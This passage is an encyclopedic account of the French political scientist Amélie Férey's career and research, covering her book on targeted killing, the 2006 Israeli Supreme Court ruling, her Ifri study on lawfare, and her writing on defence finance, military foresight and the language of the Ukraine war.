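# Amélie Férey: career and research, from targeted killing to artificial intelligence in war

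## Education, posts and teaching, 2013 to 2026

Amélie Férey (born 1989) is a French political scientist who studies how states justify the use of force, above all in Israel and the United States. She works at the Institut de recherche stratégique de l'École militaire (IRSEM), the research institute of the French armed forces ministry, where she is director of data projects and institutional relations. From 2021 to 2026 she headed the Defense Research Unit of the Institut français des relations internationales (Ifri), a think tank in Paris. She has written books on targeted killing (2020) and the language of war (2023), and since 2024 she has also written about artificial intelligence on the battlefields of Ukraine and Gaza. Her IRSEM staff profile, *Dr. Amélie Férey*, describes her field as the transformation of present-day conflict, with particular expertise in Israeli defence policy.

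### From the master's thesis to the postdoctoral years

Férey settled on her subject early. She completed a research master's degree in political theory at Sciences Po, the Paris university for the social sciences, with a 91-leaf thesis, *Justifier les assassinats ciblés aux Etats-Unis et en Israël* (2013) ("Justifying targeted killings in the United States and Israel"). The political theorist Astrid von Busekist supervised it. Librarians at the armed forces ministry catalogued the thesis under the moral aspects of war and of political violence, but not under law, which suggests that her interest was more moral than legal.

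For her doctorate, she kept the same topic, two countries and supervisor, with Ariel Colonomos as a second supervisor. She defended her thesis at Sciences Po in February 2018, according to Ifri's *Amélie Férey*. Its full title translates as "Targeted-killing policies in Israel and the United States: judging the legitimacy of state violence in a liberal democracy", and it became the book *Assassinats ciblés* (2020).

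Three French bodies funded her research: the Fondation nationale des sciences politiques (FNSP), which manages Sciences Po; the Centre national de la recherche scientifique (CNRS), the national research organisation; and IRSEM. Her biographies do not give the year or project of any of these grants. The IRSEM grant shows that the armed forces ministry, through its institute, was supporting her work well before she took her present job there.

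A contributor's note from her doctoral years, Nonfiction's *Amélie Ferey*, mentions numerous research stays in Israel and the United States. Férey was also a visiting researcher at the Centre de recherche français à Jérusalem, which the CNRS and the French foreign ministry run jointly.

After her doctorate, Férey held two postdoctoral positions, one at IRSEM and one at the Centre de recherches internationales (CERI), the international relations centre of Sciences Po. The author's note to her *Vers une guerre des normes* (2022) mentions both without dates, but they presumably fall between her thesis defence in February 2018 and her start at Ifri in 2021. On 16 January 2020, UMIFRE, the network of French research institutes abroad, listed her as an associate researcher at CERI. An associate researcher need not be a postdoctoral fellow, so the order of the two positions remains uncertain.

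As a doctoral student, she chaired the ethics-of-war section of the Association pour les études sur la guerre et la stratégie (AEGES), a scholarly association for the study of war and strategy. AEGES (2017) describes itself as an independent, non-profit platform, open to all disciplines, that works to develop research on war and win recognition for the field. Her 2020 book appeared in the association's series at CNRS Éditions, and AEGES named her as one of the scientific leads of a panel for the 2023 congress in Bordeaux, "Ce que veulent les armes" ("What weapons want"). The panel approached the ethics of war through armaments. Her article on AI in Ukraine and Gaza followed a year later.

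### Ifri and its Defense Research Unit

Thierry de Montbrial founded Ifri in 1979. In 2022 the institute described itself as an association under no administrative supervision and free to choose its own activities. It now calls itself a foundation of recognised public utility, and it relies largely on private donations from companies and individuals. Ifri counted more than 80 partner companies and organisations in 2025 and more than 90 in 2026, and it presents their money as the guarantee of its intellectual independence. This means independence from the state, since Ifri still has to keep its donors. Its general statement does not break down its income by donor or research unit.

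The Defense Research Unit (Laboratoire de recherche sur la défense, or LRD) is part of Ifri's Security Studies Center. Ifri describes the French forces as the unit's main concern, but its studies also cover wider subjects. Ifri's *Defense Research Unit* lists one on forward military bases as instruments of power and another on Latin American governments that send soldiers against drug traffickers. An older copy of Ifri's staff profile *Amélie Férey*, from when she still ran the unit, shows four military fellows attached to it.

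Férey's author's note from April 2022 uses the verb "coordinate" for her work running the unit. She was then also one of two deputy editors of *Focus stratégique*, the Security Studies Center's series of studies, alongside Laure de Rochegonde and under editor-in-chief Élie Tenenbaum. The series alternates general works with more specialised analyses. The unit's team produces many of the specialised ones, so Férey helped edit her colleagues' research as well as publishing her own.

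Her own research in those years dealt with what she called "soft" war, or pressure on an adversary by means other than armed attack. This included lawfare (using law to establish, keep or change a balance of power against an adversary), cognitive warfare (trying to influence how people on the other side think), economic sanctions and the contest between narratives. She also wrote Ifri studies on defence finance, military foresight and Israel's campaign in Gaza. *Vers une guerre des normes* carries the usual notice that its opinions are the author's alone, so its recommendations do not represent Ifri's position.

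### The move to IRSEM

Férey moved from Ifri to IRSEM between January and May 2026, probably towards the end of that period. The clearest evidence is IRSEM's May newsletter, *La Lettre* (2026), which welcomes her as a new member of staff and lists her activities from 5 May onwards. IRSEM dates the end of her time as head of the Ifri unit to 2026, without giving a month. Ifri has since added "former" to both her titles there, but older profiles remain in circulation. At least one newer page is also inconsistent. IPEM's *Amélie Férey*, a speaker's page for a 2026 investment conference, has "IFRI" under her name but gives the IRSEM post in the text below it.

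The two institutes have very different relationships with the state. IRSEM was created in 2009 and is an outside body of the Direction générale des relations internationales et de la stratégie, the armed forces ministry's directorate for international relations and strategy. In an account of its reform between 2016 and 2018, IRSEM (2025) put its staff at about forty, civilian and military, most of them researchers with doctorates. Its main task is to strengthen French research in the humanities and social sciences on defence and security. Some of that research is for the ministry's internal use, and some is for the wider scholarly community.

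The date of the move matters to readers of Férey's work because she published the 2023 book, the Ifri studies and the 2024 article on AI while employed outside the ministry. The 2020 book is harder to classify, since IRSEM had supported her research and took her on as a postdoctoral researcher around that time.

Her title at IRSEM covers data projects and institutional relations. The newsletter announcing the post does not describe its duties. The activities it records for her first month lean towards institutional relations, with meetings between her and officers, officials, politicians and people from industry.

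### The chairs on sovereignty

Alongside her IRSEM post, Férey is scientific director of the Chaires des Hautes Études pour la Souveraineté, which IP Paris (2025) calls in English the Chairs of Advanced Studies on Sovereignty. Institut Polytechnique de Paris (IP Paris), a federation of six engineering schools that includes École polytechnique, launched them on 9 December 2025 with Université PSL and ESCP Business School. The Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), France's defence procurement agency, is their patron.

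According to IP Paris' *L'Institut Polytechnique de Paris lance les Chaires des Hautes Etudes* (2025), the chairs' founders argue that French universities have done little to organise research on power and sovereignty, particularly across disciplines. The programme is to draw on engineering, organisational sociology, political science, international relations, defence studies and economics. Its founding tasks are to produce new research, map existing work in France and elsewhere, and bring in public and private partners. Thierry Coulhon, who heads IP Paris, wanted "sovereignty" to cover demography, energy, health and digital technology as well as military strength.

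The first year's work starts with narrowing this broad definition so that sovereignty can be measured. According to ESCP Business School's *ESCP Geopolitics Institute*, the chairs are to settle the scope and components of sovereignty and develop an index of it. Under the same programme, ESCP is also leading a report on strategic autonomy, due at the end of 2026. Its coordinators are Bastian Dufilhol and Maxime Lefebvre.

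IP Paris did not mention Férey in its launch announcement. The date of her appointment is not public, but she held the position by May 2026. Its subject is some distance from the ethics of killing. The position also gives her a second tie to the defence establishment, because the DGA buys weapons for the French forces and has its own interest in what a sovereignty index would count.

### Teaching

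Férey has taught since her doctoral years, when her employers included Sciences Po, Université Paris-Panthéon-Assas, the Paris Business School and Strate, a design school. By April 2022 her biography listed Sciences Po, Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne and Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan, where the French army trains its officers. In 2026 it listed Sciences Po, École polytechnique and Panthéon-Assas. Her biographies name the institutions but not the courses, so it is hard to judge how much of her research reaches future officers and engineers.

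### Public appearances

In 2026 the Institut Choiseul, a Paris think tank that publishes rankings of rising figures, named Férey to "Les 40 de la Défense", its list of forty people in defence. On 5 May she and others on the list had breakfast with General Fabien Mandon, the chief of the defence staff. They discussed a disordered and less inhibited world, and France's need to strengthen its forces and arms industry and regain control of critical capabilities.

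The same day, she appeared on *C ce soir*, a television debate programme, to discuss the naval battle around the Strait of Hormuz and its consequences for strategy and energy supplies. The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since 28 February.

On 18 May she took part in a breakfast on digital sovereignty with David Djaïz, Yann Lechelle and Mathieu Giroir. The participants stressed Europe's structural dependence on American technology and presented a Digital Resilience Index as one way of reducing it. On 20 May the Institut Choiseul held a workshop on how the armed forces and the defence industry can recruit and keep people, with particular attention to digital skills. A foreign ministry meeting on 21 May with the Turkish journalist Ragıp Soylu and Tanguy Quidelleur covered Turkish influence in Africa and Turkey's fast progress with autonomous drones and swarms.

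IRSEM summarises these exchanges without attributing positions to individual speakers. The summaries are good evidence of the circles in which Férey now moves and of how often technology comes up there, but poor evidence of her own opinions. Her attendance does not show, for example, that she argued for the resilience index. A slightly earlier event was closer to her published work. In October 2025, Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde debated military AI at the invitation of Médecins sans frontières, the medical charity, in *Gaza, Ukraine. How AI and drones are transforming the violence of war* (2025).

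### Terms from the law and ethics of war

Targeted killing is the planned killing by a state of a named or individually selected person who is not in its custody. Férey's French term for it is *assassinat ciblé*. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, who worked in the same field and later directed IRSEM, objected to the term in Défense & Sécurité Internationale's *Les éliminations ciblées sont-elles légales* (2016). He pointed out that an *assassinat* is unlawful by definition, so the term prejudges the legal question, and he preferred *élimination ciblée*, which he considered neutral. The English word "killing" does not imply that the act is unlawful.

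Two rules of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, bear directly on targeted killing. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage expected. Suppose an army wants to kill a commander who is asleep in a block of flats. Distinction determines whether he is a lawful target. If he is, proportionality still requires the attacker to weigh the military advantage of killing him against the likely deaths of his neighbours, using the information available before the attack. The law does not set a figure for "excessive", and Férey observes that the law of armed conflict in general has no interpreting body whose authority every state accepts.

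## The doctorate and book on targeted killing, 2013 to 2020

In her doctoral thesis, Férey asked how liberal democracies came to present targeted killing as legitimate after condemning it as assassination. The practice at first drew wide criticism in Europe and North America, but it became commonplace from the 2000s, during the war on terrorism. Férey wanted to know which arguments had made that change possible.

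Férey compared Israel and the United States through discourse analysis, studying how defenders of targeted killing talk about it and set the terms of the debate. She also conducted more than 40 interviews in Israel, the United States and France, which she considers the book's original contribution. Emil Archambault, who reviewed the book for the French online journal La Vie des idées, thought its main contribution was her theoretical and historical framework. He counted about 15 interviews explicitly cited in the text and wished for more. Readers cannot check how she used the uncited interviews, though they can compare her account of a judgment or a presidential speech with the original.

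CNRS Éditions published the reworked thesis in 2020 as *Assassinats ciblés. Critique du libéralisme armé* ("Targeted killings: a critique of armed liberalism"). The philosopher Frédéric Gros wrote the preface.

### Justification and legitimation

Férey distinguishes two ways a government may defend a killing, justification and legitimation. In justification, the government's lawyers reconcile the new practice with existing legal rules, as in a legal adviser's memorandum on self-defence. In legitimation, the government tries to persuade the public that the practice is right and necessary, as in a president's televised address on how a strike has made the country safer. Archambault, in *Tuer en démocratie*, the French version of his review, calls this distinction the cornerstone of her project.

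Férey concentrates on legitimation because, in liberal theory, a state must both limit its executive and explain in public why it uses force. A government that kills and keeps silent avoids the second duty, so she sharply distinguishes the killings Israel acknowledges from those its secret services carry out abroad without official recognition. Israel appeals to the rule of law to justify the killings it acknowledges, while the secret ones rest on an older idea of sovereign power that stands outside the law. Neither kind has replaced the other. Her method is limited by its focus on public arguments, which reveal little about killings that no official will discuss.

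She finds four discourses of legitimation, which she calls traditionalist, legal, consequentialist and substantial. Roughly, people who use them present targeted killing as normal, lawful, effective and morally good, respectively.

### Three lineages

Férey traces targeted killing to political assassination, strategic bombing and preventive defence. Political assassination could have supplied the selection of an individual, strategic bombing the strike from the air far behind any front line, and preventive defence the idea of acting against expected harm. Together, these allow a state to kill a particular person, at a distance, for what he may do next. Férey therefore treats the legitimation of targeted killing as a change in how states make war, not as a marginal exception.

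In Férey's account, political assassination was the most awkward of the three precursors of targeted killing, because states were adopting a technique that their opponents had first used against them. Until the seventeenth century the term referred to attacks on established power, such as the killing of a tyrant, and in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries anti-state terrorist movements took up the method. To separate their own killings from that past, Israel and the United States created an official category of targeted killing while continuing to condemn political assassination.

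Events since the book have made that boundary harder to maintain. In January 2020 the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Verfassungsblog (2026), a site for legal scholarship, reports that the Trump administration first invoked self-defence against an imminent threat, then justified the killing by claiming that he had American blood on his hands. The article treats the killing of Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, in 2026 as the end point of a gradual normalisation, with a sitting head of state killed without any legal justification. If that is right, targeted killing has begun to include the kind of killing its makers had distinguished it from.

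Férey also disputes the common criticism that targeted killings weaken states that already struggle to control their territory. She argues that the strikes remove people who challenge the order of sovereign states and so reinforce the state's monopoly on legitimate violence, especially where the host government openly or tacitly permits them. Jeangène Vilmer described such a case to Libération (2017), saying that Pakistan's intelligence services wanted the American strikes while Pakistani officials had to protest in public. The argument is much weaker where the host has not consented. The Taliban had apparently given no permission when an American drone killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda, in Kabul in 2022, and it is hard to see how the strike reinforced their authority.

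### The legal discourse and the 2006 ruling

In her analysis of the legal arguments, Férey pays particular attention to the Israeli Supreme Court's judgment of 14 December 2006. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel and the Palestinian group LAW had asked the court to declare the government's policy of targeted killing illegal. By their figures, Israeli forces had killed almost 300 members of armed organisations and about 150 nearby civilians by the end of 2005, and more than 30 attempts had failed.

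In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government*, Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch denied the petition but refused to recognise "unlawful combatants", a legal category the government had asked for. An army could attack such people at any time, like soldiers, but they would have no right to prisoner-of-war status. Aharon Barak, who wrote the main opinion, did not find enough support for this category in existing law, so members of the armed organisations were civilians. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection only "for such time" as they do. Israel had not joined the protocol, but the judges held that this rule bound it as customary law.

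Much then depended on how broadly to read those words. The petitioners' expert, the international lawyer Antonio Cassese, wanted a narrow reading, under which a man who is shooting or laying a mine is a lawful target and a man who trains or sends others is not. Barak's broader reading also counted a person who plans an attack, decides on it or sends someone to carry it out as taking a direct part, but not a person who sells the fighters food, gives them money or spreads their propaganda. He held that someone who fights once and then breaks with the group regains his protection, while someone who has made the organisation his home does not regain it between attacks, because Barak regarded his rest as preparation for the next one.

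Even against a lawful target, the army has to meet four conditions:

- It must have well-verified information about the person's identity and activities, and the burden of proof on it is heavy.
- It may not kill him if a less harmful measure is available. Where soldiers can arrest him and put him on trial without too great a risk to themselves or to bystanders, they must do that.
- After the attack there must be a thorough and independent investigation, and in suitable cases the state should consider compensating innocent people it has harmed.
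- The attack must be proportionate. Barak gave the example of a sniper firing from his balcony. Soldiers may shoot back even if they hit a neighbour, but they may not bomb the house from the air and hit dozens of residents and passers-by.

A targeted killing can therefore be lawful or unlawful, and each one must be examined separately. On the day of the ruling, the first petitioner, known as PCATI, regretted that the judges had set no clear criteria to prevent the killing of innocent civilians. The four conditions do provide some criteria, but the complaint is fair for the many cases between the sniper and the bombed house. Barak left military judgments to the army, provided that a reasonable commander could have made them.

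Archambault praises Férey's treatment of the ruling but wrongly writes, citing two pages of her book, that the case arose from an air strike with a one-ton bomb. The judgment shows that the petitioners filed their case on 24 January 2002, before the strike. The bomb fell on 22 July 2002 on the home of Salah Shehada, a wanted man in Gaza, killing him, his wife, his daughter and twelve other people. The petitioners then used the strike as an example of disproportionate harm. The mistake may be Férey's or Archambault's, but it does not affect her use of the strike to show that Israel carried out targeted killings with more than one kind of weapon.

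Férey criticizes users of the legal discourse for turning a moral disagreement into a technical one. Once a court has found a killing lawful, those who defend the killing can treat it as justified and regard the argument as over. But Barak wrote that the court was deciding a question of law, not whether Israel should adopt the policy, and he called proportionality an ethical test. A government can quote the ruling without these reservations, and Férey's criticism fits that later use better than it fits the judgment.

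Férey also finds that Israel ties its right to kill to the particular situation of its conflict with the Palestinians, while the United States claims a right of universal scope. The judgment only partly supports her account of Israel's claim. Barak relied on customary law, which binds every state and which any state may invoke. But he took the duty to prefer arrest from Israeli domestic law, and he thought arrest most practical where an army already controls the territory, as under occupation.

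The killing of al-Zawahiri shows how far apart the two positions can be. Marie Robin's *Cibler Ayman Al-Zawahiri* (2023) sets out the American view that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and that membership of the group was enough to make a man a target. American intelligence agencies believed that al-Zawahiri encouraged attacks but no longer planned them. If so, Barak's test might well have protected him, since encouragement looks closer to propaganda than to command. Lawyers disagreed over the strike within days. Michael Schmitt and William Casey Biggerstaff considered it a textbook example of a lawful attack, while Ben Saul considered it unlawful, partly because al-Qaeda had last attempted an attack on the United States in 2009.

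### Effectiveness as the master test

Consequentialist arguments judge an act by its results, and in this debate the usual one is that targeted killing works. Férey asks her readers to question effectiveness as a "metacriterion", a test that stands above all the others. She argues that people who debate only whether the killings work have tacitly accepted that effective killings would be legitimate, and have turned a political choice into a technical problem for experts.

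A critic can reply that defenders of targeted killing call it necessary, and a practice that fails cannot be necessary. Showing that it fails therefore removes the main reason for it, without conceding anything about what would follow if it succeeded. The reply is logically sound, because effectiveness can be required to justify a killing without being enough to justify it. A critic can consistently say that the policy fails and that it would be wrong even if it succeeded.

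Under the law that Férey discusses, anyone who applies the 2006 conditions must also consider effectiveness. An attack that promises no military advantage cannot be proportionate if it harms any bystander, and the preference for arrest requires comparing arrest with other measures. But Barak wrote that "[n]ot every effective measure is also a legal one," and he treated effectiveness as one consideration among several.

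He also recalled an earlier case in which the court had considered whether interrogators could use force on a suspect to find a "ticking bomb". The court ruled that they could not, even though force might save lives in such a case, so proof that torture worked would not have changed the decision. Whether Férey's objection succeeds depends largely on whether targeted killing is more like torture or an ordinary attack in war. Research into its effectiveness is essential if it is like an attack in war, but irrelevant if it is like torture, and may even be harmful in that case because it suggests that the ban is negotiable.

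Her objection is more convincing as a description of the public debate. A critic who argues only that strikes fail has no argument left when one succeeds. Someone also has to define success before anyone can measure it. After a strike killed al-Zawahiri, Élie Tenenbaum, Férey's colleague at Ifri, judged that it had hurt al-Qaeda's morale but made no notable difference to its organisation. Whether that counts as success depends on what the strike was meant to achieve.

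The case for drones also depends on what they are compared with. In his interview with Libération, Jeangène Vilmer called armed drones a lesser evil and said he was comparing them with their alternatives, not with peace. He argued that fewer American strikes in Pakistan would mean more Pakistani ground operations, which had been far worse for civilians in 2009. This is a serious consequentialist argument, and critics need to answer it with evidence about civilian deaths. But it holds only if a ground offensive is the likely alternative. The same strike might not look like the lesser evil when compared with arrest or negotiation. Férey wants the discarded alternatives to be discussed again, and a consequentialist ought to agree with her, because finding the lesser evil requires comparing all the options.

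### The appeal to liberal values

Users of the fourth discourse, the substantial one, defend targeted killings by appealing to the values the killings are supposed to protect. Robin illustrates this with examples from American presidents. When Joe Biden announced al-Zawahiri's death, he said "justice has been delivered" and spoke of protecting the innocent and defending liberty, but barely referred to international law. Robin divides such language into two strands, one about making the world safer and one about deserved punishment for the attacks of 11 September 2001. She is uneasy about how readily the second turns into revenge.

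Robin borrows Férey's four types but renames them historical, legal, strategic and moral, and calls them regimes of justification, which drops the distinction between justification and legitimation. Robin's examples also show that the types overlap. A president's claim that people no longer need to fear a dead man is both a moral claim and one about consequences. Férey's scheme is therefore more useful for identifying the parts of an argument than for sorting speeches into four categories.

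In the last part of the book, Férey doubts that targeted killing is compatible with a liberal state, if that state rests on what she calls a "democratic ethos": the rule of law, openness to public debate, and a separation of powers that restrains the executive. The Israeli policy meets part of this standard, since the Supreme Court heard the case and published its reasons, but it falls short elsewhere. The petitioners pointed out that the public never sees the evidence the army uses to choose its targets, and Barak accepted that judges could review an attack only after it had happened.

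### Drones, and the comparison with Chamayou and Gunneflo

Férey calls the association of targeted killing with armed drones misleading, because it confuses a tactic with a weapon. Her book's opening example is the killing of Osama bin Laden in 2011, which American commandos carried out on the ground, although the publisher's summary opens with the statement that states now make war mainly with drones. In her view, the drone has come to stand for the war on terrorism, so people who criticize drones are often really objecting to a form of state violence whose legality is in doubt.

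The philosopher Grégoire Chamayou took nearly the opposite view in *Théorie du drone* (2013). The contents list published by La Fabrique (2017) includes chapters on the principles of manhunting, counter-insurgency from the air and the drone as a "humanitarian weapon", and a part called "Necroethics". For Chamayou, the armed drone and targeted killing belong together, and both express a way of exercising power that he describes as hunting human beings. Jeangène Vilmer had already reviewed the book critically in *Idéologie du drone* (La Vie des idées, 2013), and Archambault notes that Jeangène Vilmer, like Férey, criticised Chamayou for conflating the weapon with the practice.

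Bin Laden's death proves that a state can carry out a targeted killing without a drone, but not that drones make little difference. Férey accepts that the practice spread as armed drones became more available, and a weapon that makes killing cheaper and safer for the attacker may change how often a government chooses it. Archambault, who thinks the book largely achieves its aim, makes the related criticism that its broad scope leaves too little room for how talk about technology, and air power itself, helped make the killings acceptable. The criticism is strong because it uses Férey's own method. Claims about precision are also a legitimating discourse, and strategic bombing is one of her three lineages. She returned to what technology changes only later, in her work on artificial intelligence.

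Her closest counterpart in English is Markus Gunneflo, a legal scholar who studied the same two countries and the same 2006 ruling. His *Targeted Killing* (2016) traces the practice back beyond the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, and the attacks of 11 September 2001, to the statecraft of both countries. He analyses the law in more detail than Férey, who treats it as one of four means of persuasion. In her terms, he writes mostly about justification, or how each government fitted the killings into existing rules.

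Férey's disagreement with Chamayou goes beyond drones. He regards targeted killing as a direct product of liberal ideology. She sees tensions within liberalism, which governments resolve by argument, and insists that the killings resulted from political choices that could have been different. The record of the 2006 case gives her view a little support. In February 2005, at a summit in Sharm el-Sheikh, Israel's prime minister announced that the country was suspending the policy, and in July the government resumed it. The pause shows that the government had a choice, though five months is too short to show that it could have stopped for good. If Chamayou is right, court rulings and public debate will do little to end the practice, whereas on Férey's view they could still lead a liberal state to decide against it.

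## Writing on law, defence finance, foresight and language, 2022 to 2026

At Ifri, Férey moved from the legal arguments about targeted killing, which she had followed in her book, to the broader question of how states use law against each other. She addresses it most fully in *Vers une guerre des normes*, which Ifri published on 5 April 2022, less than six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

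### The definition of lawfare

Férey defines lawfare by its purpose, which is to gain or keep power over an adversary. The term therefore does not require bad faith, a war or a weak legal case. A government that takes a neighbour to court over a genuine treaty breach is practising lawfare if it does so to gain the upper hand.

Charles Dunlap, the American general who popularised the word "lawfare" in 2001, defined it as using or misusing law in place of ordinary military means to reach an operational objective. Férey's definition is broader and also covers business law, sanctions and technical standards. She considers the practice old, because international law results from bargaining between states and has always reflected their relative power. When Portugal tried to keep Dutch ships away from India, for example, the Dutch East India Company commissioned the jurist Hugo Grotius to argue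 that the seas were free. But she thinks there are now more courts, wars attract more media coverage, and people increasingly confuse what is legal with what is legitimate.

A definition this wide could take in a good deal of ordinary diplomacy, so much depends on how she divides it up. Férey (2022), in *Towards a War of Norms ?*, the English summary of the study, distinguishes four forms, which the French text illustrates:

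- States reinterpret existing rules in their own favour. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the United States applied the category of "unlawful combatant" to members of al-Qaeda, the same category that the Israeli Supreme Court refused to recognise in 2006.
- They promote new rules. The United States adopted seven directives on space policy between 2017 and 2020, and China accused it of imposing purely national rules as customary law. China and Russia meanwhile backed a treaty against an arms race in space that would not have stopped them from testing anti-satellite weapons.
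- They, or people acting for them, go to court to limit what an opponent can do. One example is the complaint by the broadcaster RT France over a report on information manipulation by IRSEM and the French foreign ministry's planning centre. Such a suit costs its target time and money even if it fails.
- They accuse an opponent of breaking the law in order to damage its reputation. A Bulgarian citizen with links to Russia filed a complaint in Germany against General Philip Breedlove, NATO's supreme commander in Europe when Russia seized Crimea, for condoning war crimes.

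### The South China Sea and the Gaza flotilla

Two of Férey's cases together suggest that winning in court matters less than one might expect. China claims historical sovereignty over the whole South China Sea. The Philippines challenged that claim before an arbitral tribunal under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, and the tribunal ruled against China on 12 July 2016. China rejected the ruling and strengthened its position through national law, which since 2021 has allowed its coastguard to use force against foreign ships in waters under Chinese jurisdiction. According to Férey, the ruling had no effect, and other states could do little more than send ships through the area to assert freedom of navigation.

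The second case concerns the Israeli blockade of Gaza. In 2010 Israeli forces boarded a flotilla that had come from Turkey, and nine people died. A year later 14 ships prepared to try again. Shurat HaDin, an Israeli association of ten lawyers that defends what it considers to be Israel's interests, set out to stop them without using force:

1. It wrote to insurance companies, pointing out that the United States and the European Union classed Hamas as a terrorist organisation, to persuade them to withdraw the ships' cover.
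2. It made a similar approach to Inmarsat, the company that supplied the ships' communications. When Inmarsat did not reply, Shurat HaDin arranged a lawsuit in the name of Michelle Fendel, an American citizen living in the Israeli town of Sderot. Inmarsat cut off the service and the plaintiff dropped the case.
3. It brought a second suit in an American federal court on behalf of a man whom a Hamas attack had injured, arguing that illegal organisations were paying for the flotilla. The court rejected it.
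4. It told the Greek minister for civil protection that the ships had neither insurance nor communications. The Greek authorities then prevented all 14 from leaving port.

Férey concludes that Israel got what it wanted without bloodshed, at almost no cost and without risk to its government's reputation. She presents the affair as joint work by Israel's military lawyers and private actors, but every step she describes was taken by Shurat HaDin. For Greece, she gives only the sequence of events, and the Greek government may have had its own reasons for stopping the ships. The evidence about Inmarsat is stronger, because the company gave in after it was sued and the lawsuit then ended. The Philippines won its case against China but changed little at sea. Shurat HaDin never won a judgment, but a company that fears a lawsuit is much easier to pressure than a great power.

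### The objection to the word

Many lawyers dislike the word "lawfare" because it can discredit a legal claim before anyone has examined it. An army accused of war crimes can use the word to present the accusation as an attack and avoid discussing what its soldiers did.

Férey's history of the word contains good evidence for this objection, though she never puts it in those terms. In 2006 and 2007, David Rivkin and Lee Casey, two conservative American lawyers, used "lawfare" to mean the political exploitation of real abuses by American troops, such as the massacre at Haditha in Iraq, and described al-Qaeda as an experienced practitioner of it. The American *National Defense Strategy* of 2005 had already listed international forums and judicial processes alongside terrorism as strategies of the weak. Férey judges that Americans use the word mainly as a reproach, to weaken the binding force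 of international law, while their own government uses law to great effect.

Férey's answer is partly to apply the word "lawfare" to everyone. In her account, the United States and Israel practise it as much as Russia does, and the Palestinian Authority practises it when it turns to the courts to make Israel respect international law. Calling a claim lawfare therefore does not show whether it is justified. She also notes that NATO uses the term "legal operations", which is not polemical. This does not help much, because the term still makes a court case sound like a military manoeuvre.

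Férey also argues that a state can use norms strategically without destroying their authority. The law of the sea supports her view, since it now includes the freedom of navigation that Grotius defended in a brief for a trading company. But an army that applies her ideas also needs a way to recognise well-founded claims, and the tool she recommends, NATO's 2018 matrix for identifying legal operations, does not provide one. Its three criteria are an intention to harm, the legal instrument used and the potential impact, and a hostile government that backed a true accusation could meet all of them. She advises rebutting accusations in particular when the facts are not established, which leaves open what the army should do when they are.

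### Recommendations to the French forces

Férey wants France to prepare for this kind of conflict, gather intelligence on it and acquire the means to respond. Preparation means including legal operations in military exercises, building links with the ministries of foreign affairs, justice and finance, and treating military lawyers as people who propose courses of action. She acknowledges that the last idea still meets resistance.

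She recommends gathering legal intelligence by monitoring treaties, United Nations debates and foreign legislation in peacetime as well as in war. NATO's legal office already circulates a monthly bulletin of this kind, and since September 2021 the French ministry's legal directorate has sent its own review to nearly 400 officers and legal advisers. She argues that Russia's legal groundwork could have helped observers guess that the invasion of Ukraine was imminent. That is plausible, but she wrote after the invasion. To know how useful the warning sign is, an analyst would also have to count the times a government prepared a similar legal case and did not attack.

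The response can be defensive or offensive. On the defensive side, she asks the army to explain the legal basis of its operations in public, through press releases and press conferences. Her example is the French air strike near the village of Bounti, Mali, in January 2021. The army's statements could suggest that it had identified its targets by their sex and age, and so invited comparison with American "signature strikes", which rely on such general traits. She says French practice was different, but the only document she cites on the strike is the army's own statement. Better communication also cannot settle whether a strike was lawful.

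On the offensive side, France would promote its own interpretations, negotiate treaties to its advantage, go to court to neutralise an enemy and make better use of the posts French officials hold in international bodies. It could also work through lawyers' associations, lobbies and think tanks. All this would require money and more legal staff. Férey, who was writing at a think tank herself, does not discuss how such a role would affect its independence.

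### Arms finance and military foresight

Férey uses "norms" in the title of the lawfare study to mean technical and moral standards as well as legal ones. Five months later, in *"Don't Bank on the Bombs"* (22 September 2022), she turned to sustainable finance rules, which affect the defence industry directly. Ifri presents the problem as a clash between two European priorities. Russia's invasion had underlined the need to upgrade Europe's armed forces, while the urgency of climate change required the European Union to move towards climate neutrality. A bank that wants a sustainable portfolio may hesitate to lend to a maker of shells, even when governments are asking for more shells.

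*Imagining Beyond the Imaginary* (30 March 2023) examines how armed forces think about the future. It starts from Red Team Défense, a French programme in which science-fiction writers imagined threats for the armed forces ministry. In red teaming, a group takes the adversary's side or deliberately challenges an organisation's plans. In a serious game, players work through a situation for training or analysis. Ifri describes the aim as getting round the weight of military hierarchy, the tendency of colleagues to think alike, and cognitive biases. An officer may find it easier to defeat a general's plan in a game than to contradict him in a meeting. It is harder to establish whether the exercise improves decisions, because a scenario can be useful without coming true.

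### The language of the war in Ukraine

In *Les mots, armes d'une nouvelle guerre ?* ("Words, weapons of a new war?"), Férey (2024) returned to the subject of her thesis, the public defence of violence. Le Robert, best known for its dictionaries, published it. The book starts from the idea that communication and information have become fields of military operations in their own right. With examples from the war between Russia and Ukraine, Férey asks which arguments make a war seem legitimate, how social networks, the press, telephones and satellites spread them, and whom people can believe amid so much disinformation.

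One example in Férey's lawfare study is the Russian term "compatriot". By widening its meaning, Russia enlarged the territory where it could claim to have people to defend. In 2008, after the war with Georgia, President Dmitry Medvedev claimed a right to protect Russian citizens living abroad. Russian law also counts former Soviet citizens, emigrants from the Russian Empire and the descendants of both as compatriots. Férey explains that Russia extended its claim of protection to Russian speakers in eastern Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022.

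The other is "special operation", the official name for the 2022 invasion. Russia first recognised the separatist republics of Luhansk and Donetsk as independent, which it had to do before it could present an attack on Ukraine as help for two other states. On 24 February it notified the United Nations of a military intervention under Article 51 of the Charter, which allows self-defence. Russian officials also alleged genocide and cited the Western interventions in Kosovo and Libya as precedents. Férey thinks this discourse serves to justify repeated violations and portray the existing rules as unfair, rather than to be legally consistent.

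### National courts in the 2026 article

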